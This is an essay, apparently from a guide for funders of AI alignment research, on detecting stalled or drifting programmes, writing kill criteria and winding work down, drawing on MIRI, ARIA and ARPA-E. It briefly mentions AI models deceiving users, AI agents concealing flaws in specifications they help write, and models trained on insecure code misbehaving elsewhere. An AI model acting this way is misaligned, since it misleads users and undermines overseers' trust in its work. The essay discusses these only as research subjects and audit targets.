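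A stuck team may also produce results that only restate what it already knew. In 2018 two MIRI researchers expressed logical induction in the standard language of probability by building a reasoner that trusted a logical inductor and regularly received its beliefs. MIRI called this "arguably cheating" and doubted that it gave the theory any new desirable properties. Restatements can still be useful. This one showed that people need to be careful about what they mean by standard probabilistic reasoning, and mathematicians often make progress by expressing one theory in terms of another. The reader can ask for one consequence of the new version that would have been hard to get from the old one.

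None of these signs proves much alone. Suppose each appears in 70% of stuck programmes and 50% of healthy ones. A funder who starts with odds of one to four that a programme is on course, and then sees all four signs, might lower the odds to about one to fifteen. But this calculation treats the signs as independent, when they often share a cause. A healthy team that has just moved from theory to software will hire engineers, build tools and describe its problem in new terms in the same year. The signs are more worrying in year three than in year one.

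A lead's feeling of progress is weak evidence as well. Soares felt less confused every week in 2019, and a year later the project had largely failed. He may have been right each week, since a person can learn a lot about an approach that turns out not to work. But if understanding improves every week, the lead should be able to explain something after a year that they could not have explained before.

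### Lakatos's test

The philosopher Imre Lakatos worked on a similar problem around 1970. He noticed that when a theory fails, scientists usually keep its central ideas and adjust the assumptions around them, and that they are often right to. He called a research programme progressive if its adjustments lead to new predictions and some of these come true, and degenerating if the adjustments only explain away failures.

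Astronomers made the same adjustment to Newton's theory twice in the nineteenth century. Uranus was straying from its calculated path, so Urbain Le Verrier proposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it and calculated where that planet should be. In 1846 astronomers found Neptune close to that position. Mercury was also straying, and Le Verrier proposed another planet, Vulcan, near the Sun. Nobody could confirm it existed, and Einstein explained Mercury's orbit without it in 1915. Proposing Vulcan was reasonable because astronomers could look for it. If Newton's defenders had kept changing its proposed position to places nobody had searched, they would have been patching the theory.

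The test works well for a programme that runs experiments. Each time the team changes its theory after a failure, the reader can record what the new version predicts that the old one didn't. If three or four changes produce no new prediction that comes true, the programme is probably degenerating.

Theory without experiments has no such predictions to check. Lakatos's work on mathematics offers a partial substitute. Leonhard Euler proposed that if *V*, *E* and *F* are the numbers of corners, edges and faces of a solid with flat sides, then *V* − *E* + *F* = 2. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a solid picture frame, with a hole through the middle, can have 16 corners, 32 edges and 16 faces, which gives 0.

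One could save the formula by declaring that a picture frame isn't a proper solid. That removes the counterexample and teaches nobody anything. Mathematicians who asked why the formula failed eventually found that the total depends on the number of holes, *g*:

*V* − *E* + *F* = 2 − 2*g*.

The repaired formula covers the frame and also gives −2 for a solid with two holes, a result nobody had built into it. A reader can likewise ask whether a repair to an alignment theory settles any case other than the one that prompted it. Logical induction did well by this standard, since most of its desirable properties followed without anyone building them in.

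The substitute is weaker than the original test, however. Finding a planet where a theory predicted it is evidence that the theory describes the world, whereas a theorem's surprising consequences show only that it is mathematically fruitful. Many beautiful theories would pass, and they may do nothing to make AI safer. The test can also fail good early work, because a team still looking for the right concepts has no theory to draw consequences from. MIRI's work on logical uncertainty, for example, would have had little to show by this test in 2014.

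Lakatos also set no time limit. He allowed scientists to stay with a degenerating programme, since some recover, but thought that research foundations should refuse to fund it. Paul Feyerabend objected that if a programme may recover at any time, the test can never show that anyone was wrong to continue. The objection is serious for a theory of scientific rationality, but it matters less to a funder, who has to set a time limit anyway.

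### Detecting drift

A team can also fail while answering new questions every year, if those are no longer the questions the funder agreed to pay for. This usually happens in small, sensible steps. The invented programme from earlier sections set out to estimate how often a network would deceive its users. Suppose that in its first year the team limits itself to very small networks. In the second, it finds "deceive" too hard to define and studies wrong answers of every kind instead. In the third, it discovers that its method makes ordinary testing more efficient, and works on that.

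Nobody decided to stop studying deception, but if the current work succeeded completely, it would give AI companies cheaper tests of ordinary behaviour, which they would probably have paid for themselves.

To detect gradual drift, the reader should compare the team's current statement of its research question with the original one, because comparing each year's statement with the previous year's will miss it. If every version keeps 80% of the one before, only about half of the original remains after three years and a third after five. The reader should also ask how much of the original question the team would have answered if all its current work succeeded.

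The team's stated question can also stay the same while its work changes, so the reader should check how the team spends its time. A team of four has 24 person-months in each half-year. If the reader judges that 20 of these went to the original question in the first half-year, and 15, nine and four in the next three, the programme has drifted. A change in what the team means by a word such as "deception" is harder to see. To check for one, the team can keep ten examples from the first month, each marked as deception or not, and apply its latest definition to them. If six of the ten are now classified differently, the team is using the same word for a different subject.

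MIRI's 2017 research does not seem to have drifted. When MIRI announced the failure, it quoted the three themes from 2018 in their original words and judged the work by them. It could do so only because it had published them. The work itself may have shifted more than the themes suggest, since phrases such as "new low-level foundations for optimization" could cover many kinds of work.

Stagnation can lead to drift, because a team stuck on a hard question will be drawn to an easier one nearby. Forbidding every change may only keep the team stuck, so the funder needs a way to recognise a change that the team had good reason to make.

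### Drift or a reasoned change of course

The best evidence of whether a team changed direction deliberately or drifted is when the lead wrote down the reason for the change. If the lead wrote it down before the new work had any results, the reason probably caused the change. Once the new work has succeeded, anybody can think of a reason for having done it. ARIA, for example, could point to its written assumptions when it changed its plan.

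The funder should then ask the original sponsor whether it would accept the new aim, since a lead who guesses the answer will tend to imagine a generous sponsor. The sponsor may have grown fond of the team, so it is better to ask whether it would pay strangers to do the same work on the same terms.

MIRI's move into its 2017 research passes both tests fairly well. MIRI explained the move early on, and its reasons included that engineers could now contribute and that recent progress in machine learning made speed more important. In 2018 Soares also gave old supporters a simple way to judge the new work, writing that people who were not excited by logical induction probably would not be excited by this either. The research then failed, which shows that a well-reasoned change of direction does not guarantee success.

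MIRI's later move from research to public communication is harder to judge. Its leaders chose the move openly and explained it, so it was not drift in the strict sense. In 2020, before choosing a replacement, they had also recorded their reasons for leaving the old research. But MIRI began the communication work in 2023 and announced the full strategy in 2024, so an outsider can't tell whether the reasons for choosing communication came before its first successes.

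MIRI said in 2024 that it did not know how many of those who had funded its alignment research in 2019 would support the new work. It had not needed to find out, because donors had given generously in 2020 and 2021 and it had then spent less on research, leaving it with about $16 million, enough for just over two years. Donors who give to a charity's general funds accept that its plans may change, and many of MIRI's may have been pleased with the change. But some of the money probably came from people who thought they were funding mathematics. The terms of a sheltered programme can require the lead to ask the sponsor before spending reserves on a new aim.

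Neither test should be automatic. The researchers who found that training a model on insecure code could make it misbehave elsewhere had no reason to expect that result, so they could not have written down a prediction of it first. A lead who wants to follow up such a surprise can write a new one-page proposal, with its own chain of steps to safer AI, and the funder can judge it as if it came from another team. If the funder declines, the work may still deserve support from somebody else, but the remaining years of shelter do not carry over, because the funder promised them for a different problem.

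## Writing kill criteria and deciding whether to stop

A funder who concludes that a programme is stuck, or that it now works on something else, still has to act. A programme can usually continue without anyone deciding that it should, but to stop it, somebody has to raise the subject and then tell the team. Stopping is easier if the funder and the research lead wrote their kill criteria while they still agreed about the aim.

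### Three kinds of criterion

A team can miss a result it should have reached by now. An assumption behind the plan can turn out to be false. The world can also change so that the work will come too late or is no longer needed. Each of these needs its own kind of kill criterion. The examples below are for the invented programme on deception.

| Kind | Badly written | Well written |
|---|---|---|
| A state not reached by a date | "We will stop if progress after three years is disappointing." | "By month 36 we will have a method that works on networks with two layers of learned weights, or an example on which every such method must fail. If we have neither, work on the method ends." |
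| A founding assumption shown false | "We will stop if neural networks turn out to be impossible to understand." | "Our method reads internal signals that we assume will survive further training. If they disappear from eight of ten test networks after another month of training, we decide within 30 days whether the method can work without them." |
| A change in the world | "We will stop if AI moves too fast." | "If someone releases a more accurate method than ours, or if our expected finishing date falls after the date when a named panel expects AI systems to do this research themselves, we decide within 30 days whether to continue." |

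Everyone can agree to badly written kill criteria because nobody has to say what the criteria mean. After three years, the programme lead will find the progress encouraging, the funder will find it disappointing, and neither will be able to show that the other is wrong.

A criterion with a date should describe what the team will know or be able to do by then, because a team can run 40 experiments on schedule and learn nothing. The US Department of Energy (2026) similarly asks its grant holders for technical milestones that demonstrate an achievement instead of a completed task. In the well-written example, a proof that no such method can exist would also count as reaching the state. The work would then end because its founding assumption had been proved false, and the team would leave with a useful result.

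A kill criterion is more useful if it names an assumption that the particular method needs and a test of that assumption that takes a month. "Stop if networks are impossible to understand" can never be met, because someone may try a new approach next year.

The third bad example doesn't specify what AI would be moving too fast for. MIRI gave up its 2017 research partly because it no longer expected to finish in time. A criterion can express that judgement as a comparison between the date the programme is expected to finish and the date by which it needs to finish. The expected date should come from the lead's sealed forecasts, because a lead who wanted to continue could otherwise give an earlier one.

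### Why people keep failing projects going

In the classic experiment on this subject, Staw (1976, *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*) had 240 business students each play an executive at a company in financial trouble. The company had $10 million to spend on developing either its consumer products or its industrial products. Some students made this choice themselves, and others read that somebody else had made it. All of them then saw how the two product lines had performed over the next five years and decided how to spend another $20 million.

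Students gave the most money to a failing product line when they had chosen it themselves. When the first investment had gone well, it made no difference who had chosen it. Staw reasoned that people responsible for a bad decision may commit more money to it, and so risk losing even more.

Later researchers have had trouble repeating this result. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, gave a Polish translation of the same story to 365 people, about 50% more than in the original. Participants put more money into successful products than failing ones, and it made no detectable difference who had made the first choice. Białek and colleagues left out one step, the brief written justification of the first choice that Staw had required from his students, because they thought it confused the question.

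*A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), which was preregistered, found partial support for Staw. FORRT's page on replications of Staw's experiment, *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, lists one failure (the Polish study) and one mixed result. A funder should therefore not assume that a lead will keep putting money into a failing programme just because it was the lead's idea. Personal responsibility may matter only in some conditions, and having to defend the choice in writing could be one of them.

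*Stuck in the Past* (Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin, 2006) distinguishes several reasons a manager might persist with a failing product. Some depend on the manager's part in the original decision. Another depends only on beliefs, because a manager who was optimistic at the start may give too little weight to bad news. A newcomer brought in by a funder has no past decision to defend, but may still have picked up the lead's optimism if they have read only the lead's reports.

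The most useful experiments for someone writing kill criteria are by Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997). In *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* they asked senior executives whether to withdraw a failing new product, and found a strong bias towards carrying on. They then tested five ways to reduce it. Neither giving the executives better information nor asking them to commit at launch to a stopping rule of their own helped much. The two methods that worked best were committing the executives in advance to a rule set for them, and bringing in a new decision maker to decide whether to stop. The new decision maker did slightly better than the rule, but no method removed the bias completely.

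The participants were business executives judging products in controlled experiments, and a funder of alignment theory will rarely have evidence as clear as a sales figure. Still, the results suggest that better write-ups may not be enough to make anyone stop. They also suggest that kill criteria may do little to protect a lead who writes them alone, perhaps because someone who believes in a project sets a standard that it seems certain to meet. The funder should write the first draft of the criteria, preferably using wording that it applies to all its programmes, and let the lead correct the technical details.

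### How managers at ARPA-E changed and ended projects

ARPA-E, the US government's agency for high-risk energy research, has used written milestones on hundreds of projects. According to the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017), the law requires ARPA-E's programme directors to recommend ending projects that fail to meet expectations. The average award is $2.3 million, and projects are initially planned to last six months to four years.

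At ARPA-E, the programme director meets each project team every quarter and rates the project green, yellow or red. A green project is on track. A yellow project has missed milestones but can recover. A red project has missed a critical milestone and may not recover. ARPA-E (2023) itself defines a red project as one that is unlikely to meet its final targets or is significantly behind schedule.

The National Academies' *ARPA-E's Internal Operations*, a chapter of the 2017 assessment, reports Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney's analysis of these ratings. Across all quarters, 55% of ratings were green, 38% yellow and 7% red. The table gives the chance of each rating in the following quarter.

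| Rating now | Red next quarter | Yellow next quarter | Green next quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 66% | 29% | 5% |
| Yellow | 8% | 71% | 21% |
| Green | 1% | 21% | 78% |

A red project therefore had about a one-in-three chance of a better rating three months later. That estimate is probably a little high, because it excludes projects that ARPA-E ended before the next quarter.

About 39% of projects had at least one red quarter. But of the 440 completed projects in the analysis, ARPA-E ended only 25 (about 6%) early. It changed plans much more often. At least 45% of projects had a milestone added or deleted, and the average project gained half a year and $0.2 million. When a team missed a milestone, the director tried to find out why, and might then lower the target, move the date or drop the milestone. The director might also make later milestones harder if a team met one easily.

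Of the 25 projects that ended early, 22 were rated red in their last quarter. This is weaker evidence for the rating system than it seems, because the programme director who rates a project also recommends whether to end it, and is unlikely to rate it green after deciding that it should end.

In a later paper, *Know when to fold 'em*, Goldstein and Kearney (2020) describe these powers as options to abandon, shrink or expand a project. They found that staff often changed projects, especially their timelines, and responded more to poor performance than to strong performance. Projects that lost time or money were less likely to produce short-term results than other projects that ended up about the same size. Staff may have correctly picked out the weaker projects, or the cuts themselves may have reduced the results. Goldstein and Kearney conclude that this kind of management can make public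 research funding more productive when the funder also accepts high risks at the start.

ARPA-E also offers a rough check on the idea of bringing in a new decision maker. Its programme directors serve terms of about three years, so 70% of projects had at least one change of director. Goldstein and Kearney found no significant relationship between such a change and the chance that a project ended early. That seems to conflict with the 1997 experiments, but the test is weak because only 25 projects ended early, and the new directors arrived when their predecessors left, not to decide whether a particular project should stop.

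### When a criterion should end the work automatically

ARPA-E had no fixed rule for ending projects, and some of its projects recovered after several red quarters in a row. The National Academies point out that a rule such as "two red quarters and you're out" could end a good project because its lead scientist was ill for a few months. This rule would have ended about two thirds of the projects that turned red, based on the ratings in the table.

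On the other hand, the executives in the 1997 experiments did better with a preset rule than with their own judgement. A funder can reconcile the two findings by considering the consequences of a false alarm. If a criterion ends the work automatically, a false alarm can end a good programme, but if it only forces a decision, the result is just an unnecessary meeting.

An automatic ending makes sense only when two strangers would agree on whether the condition holds and when almost nothing could justify continuing if it does. For example, if the whole plan depends on access to one company's models and the company permanently withdraws that access, the programme can end without a meeting. A proof that the method cannot work also qualifies, once an outsider has checked it and confirmed that it covers the method the team is using.

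A failed assumption or a change in the world should usually require a decision about whether to stop, rather than stop the programme automatically, because the team may be able to use its skills on a revised plan.

When a programme misses a date, the funder can make stopping the default, so that the work ends unless somebody who did not choose the programme writes a page explaining why it should continue. The page should name something that has changed since the date was set, such as a long illness or a new result. This keeps ARPA-E's flexibility without letting a programme continue through inaction. The terms can allow only one extension, of at most 12 months.

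### How ARIA came to cancel its £18 million competition

ARIA planned to give one non-profit organisation £18 million to develop the machine-learning part of Safeguarded AI. The organisation would have adapted frontier AI models, the most capable ones available, to work with the programme's mathematical tools. In the first phase, ARIA funded up to five teams for three and a half months to write full proposals, from which it would choose the winner.

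By late 2025 David Dalrymple, who directed the programme, doubted that this was worth doing. In an interview that ARIA published on 28 November 2025, he said that every frontier model of the previous 12 months, four or five in all, had been more capable than he expected. He now expected that many of the abilities the £18 million was meant to buy would arrive soon without ARIA's help.

Even so, Dalrymple was going to let the competition finish. Applications were about to close, and he told two colleagues that ARIA would more likely than not choose nobody. ARIA's chief technology officer replied, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple admitted he had not thought of this. He quickly agreed, and so did the chief executive when they called him.

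The story comes from ARIA's own account of a decision it was pleased with, but Dalrymple had little reason to invent the detail that someone else had to suggest stopping. He does not seem to have been defending a past choice, as Staw's students may have been, because he already expected to reject every applicant. He had treated the competition as something that had to run to its end. A written criterion is useful even to someone with no bias, because it prompts them to consider stopping.

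### Whether a written criterion would have acted sooner

Suppose ARIA had recorded its forecasts for AI progress at the start, together with this rule: "If two frontier models in a row exceed our forecast, we decide within 30 days whether to go ahead with the competition." At four or five models a year, the second would have arrived five or six months into the run, so ARIA would have faced the decision around the middle of 2025, roughly half a year before it did. That might have spared some teams months of work on proposals that nobody would fund.

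The rule would also have produced more false alarms. If each model has an even chance of exceeding an honest forecast, two in a row will do so by luck one time in four, and four in a row one time in 16. A false alarm rate of one in four is acceptable for a rule that only forces a decision, but would be far too high for one that ends a programme automatically.

But the rule would have needed forecasts specific enough to be proved wrong, and in 2024 ARIA might have chosen a poor measure of progress. The rule also would not have settled what to do with the money. Dalrymple praised ARIA for cancelling the competition immediately while giving him time to work out the new plan. It is sensible to decide whether to stop before deciding what to do next, because a team that needs a replacement plan first will stop later.

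ARIA also cancelled a further round of funding for applications such as energy networks and clinical trials, which was meant to show that its safeguards offered a much safer way to use powerful AI than an ordinary chatbot service. ARIA cancelled this round because rapid progress had disproved a founding assumption, that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. The first competition, by contrast, ended because a change in the world had made it unnecessary. A criterion for the second round could have been quite simple: "If anyone openly releases a model that meets our definition of high-risk, we reconsider."

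### Whether the new aims keep to the original goal

By May 2026 Nora Ammann had succeeded Dalrymple, who stayed on as a technical adviser. Ammann had helped run the programme since before it began, so she knew the work well, but she was not the kind of newcomer who did best in the experiments on failing products. If ARIA wants a fresh judgement on whether to continue, it will have to ask someone else.

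ARIA left the existing contracts for its mathematical tools unchanged. It is also spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, which will test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. It chose cybersecurity partly because results come faster there, which matters more if AI will change society sooner.

ARIA says that its vision and core mission remain the same, but this is only partly right. The original thesis had two aims: to show that AI could do valuable work in critical settings under mathematical guarantees, and to use that demonstration to build agreement that powerful AI should run only behind a gatekeeper. If everything in the new plan succeeded, ARIA would achieve most of the first aim, though in different industries and with more general tools, but little of the second. In the revised thesis, ARIA still hopes to change what governments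 and AI developers think is possible, but better software security would not by itself restrict how anyone uses a powerful model.

ARIA announced the change and published its reasons before the new projects had any results, so this is not drift. The change could still confuse someone comparing the old and new documents, because "Technical Area 2" used to mean machine learning and now means applications, though an appendix to the thesis explains this. Anyone who supported the programme only for the gatekeepers should judge it as a new proposal.

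The revised thesis lists open questions, including whether frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030. ARIA could turn this question into a kill criterion by having auditors check every six months whether AI agents conceal flaws in the specifications they help to write, and reconsidering its plan if the agents do so repeatedly. But the thesis also promises a "dynamic stance", regularly "recalibrating what counts as the new ambitious frontier". This is reasonable in a fast-moving field, but if the target moves every year, nobody can establish that the programme has missed it. Each new version of the target therefore needs a date after which ARIA can no longer change it.

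### Comparing the programme with the next best use of the money

The earlier threshold of a 2% chance of success assumes that the money would otherwise sit idle. Most funders have other proposals, and then the threshold depends on the best of them. Write *p* for the programme's chance of being viable, *V* for the value of success and *c* for the remaining cost, and use *p*′, *V*′ and *c*′ for the best alternative. If viable approaches are equally likely to succeed in both, the funder should continue while

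*pV*/*c* > *p*′*V*′/*c*′.

When the costs and values are equal, this becomes *p* > *p*′.

In the invented example from the last section, the programme's chance of being viable is 12% after one missed milestone and 7% after two. Suppose the best alternative has an 8% chance, at equal cost and value. The funder continues after the first miss, because 12% is more than 8%. It stops after the second, even though 7% is well above 2%.

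Of 100 such programmes, 20 would be viable and 80 hopeless. After two years, five viable programmes and about 65 hopeless ones would have missed twice. Stopping all 70 would lose the five viable ones but free enough money to start 70 alternatives, of which between five and six should be viable, a small net gain. If the funder instead stopped every programme after its first miss, it would lose ten viable programmes and gain between six and seven.

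Because the gain is so small, modest changes in the assumptions can reverse the decision. If hiring a new team adds a quarter to the alternative's cost, the threshold falls from 8% to 6.4%, and the programme continues after its second miss. If instead finishing the programme would cost half as much as the entire alternative, the threshold is 4%, and the programme continues after a third miss, though only just, and stops after a fourth. Money already spent should affect these calculations only if it has lowered the cost of finishing.

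New proposals also have an unfair advantage, since they have not yet had a chance to miss a target. The same outside reader should estimate the chances of success for both the current programme and the alternative, and ask what the alternative's researchers have already tried. No reader can reliably tell a 7% chance from an 8% one, but if the funder and the lead agree on the threshold in advance, they will not have to argue about a close case when one of them badly wants to win.

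### Whether kill criteria bring back short-term pressure

Shelter is meant to free researchers from deadlines, and a kill criterion can look like another deadline. Ederer and Manso's lemonade experiment supports this objection, since players who knew their game might end early explored much less. A lead who fears being stopped in month 36 may spend three years on whichever version of the problem is most likely to be finished by then.

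A funder can reduce this pressure by continuing to pay the team after the work stops. Under the five-year timetable, the funder cannot cut the budget before month 36. If the invented programme misses its milestone in months 12 and 24, the work stops after the second miss but the salaries continue. The team can spend the third year on the better alternative, if it has the skills, or on another question within the original aim. Players in the lemonade experiment lost their game and their income together, so it did not test how people behave when they stand to lose only the project. Some researchers will care more about the project than the salary, and they will still feel the pressure.

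The funder should also keep the number of criteria small. The Department of Energy normally expects at least one milestone every quarter and a formal decision about whether to continue at the end of each budget period. A sheltered programme could reasonably copy the end-of-period decision if the period is three years long, but quarterly milestones would bring back the pressure that the objection describes.

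ARIA now sets different timescales for different kinds of work. It calls its theoretical and infrastructure projects long-horizon bets and did not alter their contracts when the rest of the programme changed. In its latest call for cybersecurity teams, it asks them to work in eight-week cycles, with a separate group attacking what they build. Eight weeks is enough time for a team to find out whether a piece of software resists attack, but usually not whether a new mathematical language was a good idea.

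Some pressure will remain despite these precautions, because any condition that can end a programme gives its lead a reason to avoid meeting it. A funder who won't accept any such pressure must be willing to pay for programmes that nobody expects to succeed.

### Winding a programme down

Once the funder has decided to stop, it owes the team the notice it promised. ARIA handled this well for its applications projects. When it cancelled the next round of funding, it let all existing projects run to their scheduled end and said it might extend a few that had made exceptional progress. It announced both decisions together, so the teams did not have to guess whether their contracts were safe.

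The team should write its final account early in the notice period, before people leave for other jobs. The account can follow the template of the earlier write-ups, with an extra page on whether the programme failed because of poor execution, a hard problem or a wrong theory. If team members disagree about the cause, each should write a separate paragraph, because a compromise would hide the most useful information. Two months of work by four researchers would cost about £167,000, which is a lot for one document but a small part of the £3 million already spent.

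Some researchers will believe they can still save the work, and occasionally they will be right. MIRI let some of its staff try after its leaders had given up on the 2017 research. A funder can allow this with a firm limit, such as two people for six months, working on one question they choose and write down before they start. At the invented programme's rates this costs £250,000, which can come out of the £1 million set aside for the first year of the exit. The outside reader then checks whether they answered the question. If they did, the funder can consider a new proposal from them; otherwise the attempt ends, with no extension.

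The researchers will usually be the first to know that a programme is failing, and they have the most to lose by saying so. A long notice period does not solve this problem. Suppose a researcher realises in month 24 that the method is hopeless, and reviewers would otherwise discover it in month 36. With two years' notice, the researcher's pay ends in month 48 if they speak up and in month 60 if they keep quiet. They lose 12 months' salary by speaking up, the same as they would with three months' notice.

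The funder can remove this penalty by counting the notice period from month 36, even when someone reports the failure earlier. This costs nothing extra, because the funder has already promised the money for all three years. Staff should also be able to write to the outside reader without going through the lead, and the terms should forbid the lead from dismissing anyone for doing so.

Leads need some protection too, since ending a programme can look like a personal failure. The funder can promise to consider a new proposal from any lead who recommends stopping before a criterion requires it. At ARIA, Dalrymple told his colleagues that his own competition would probably fund nobody, agreed to cancel it, and then helped design the plan that replaced it.
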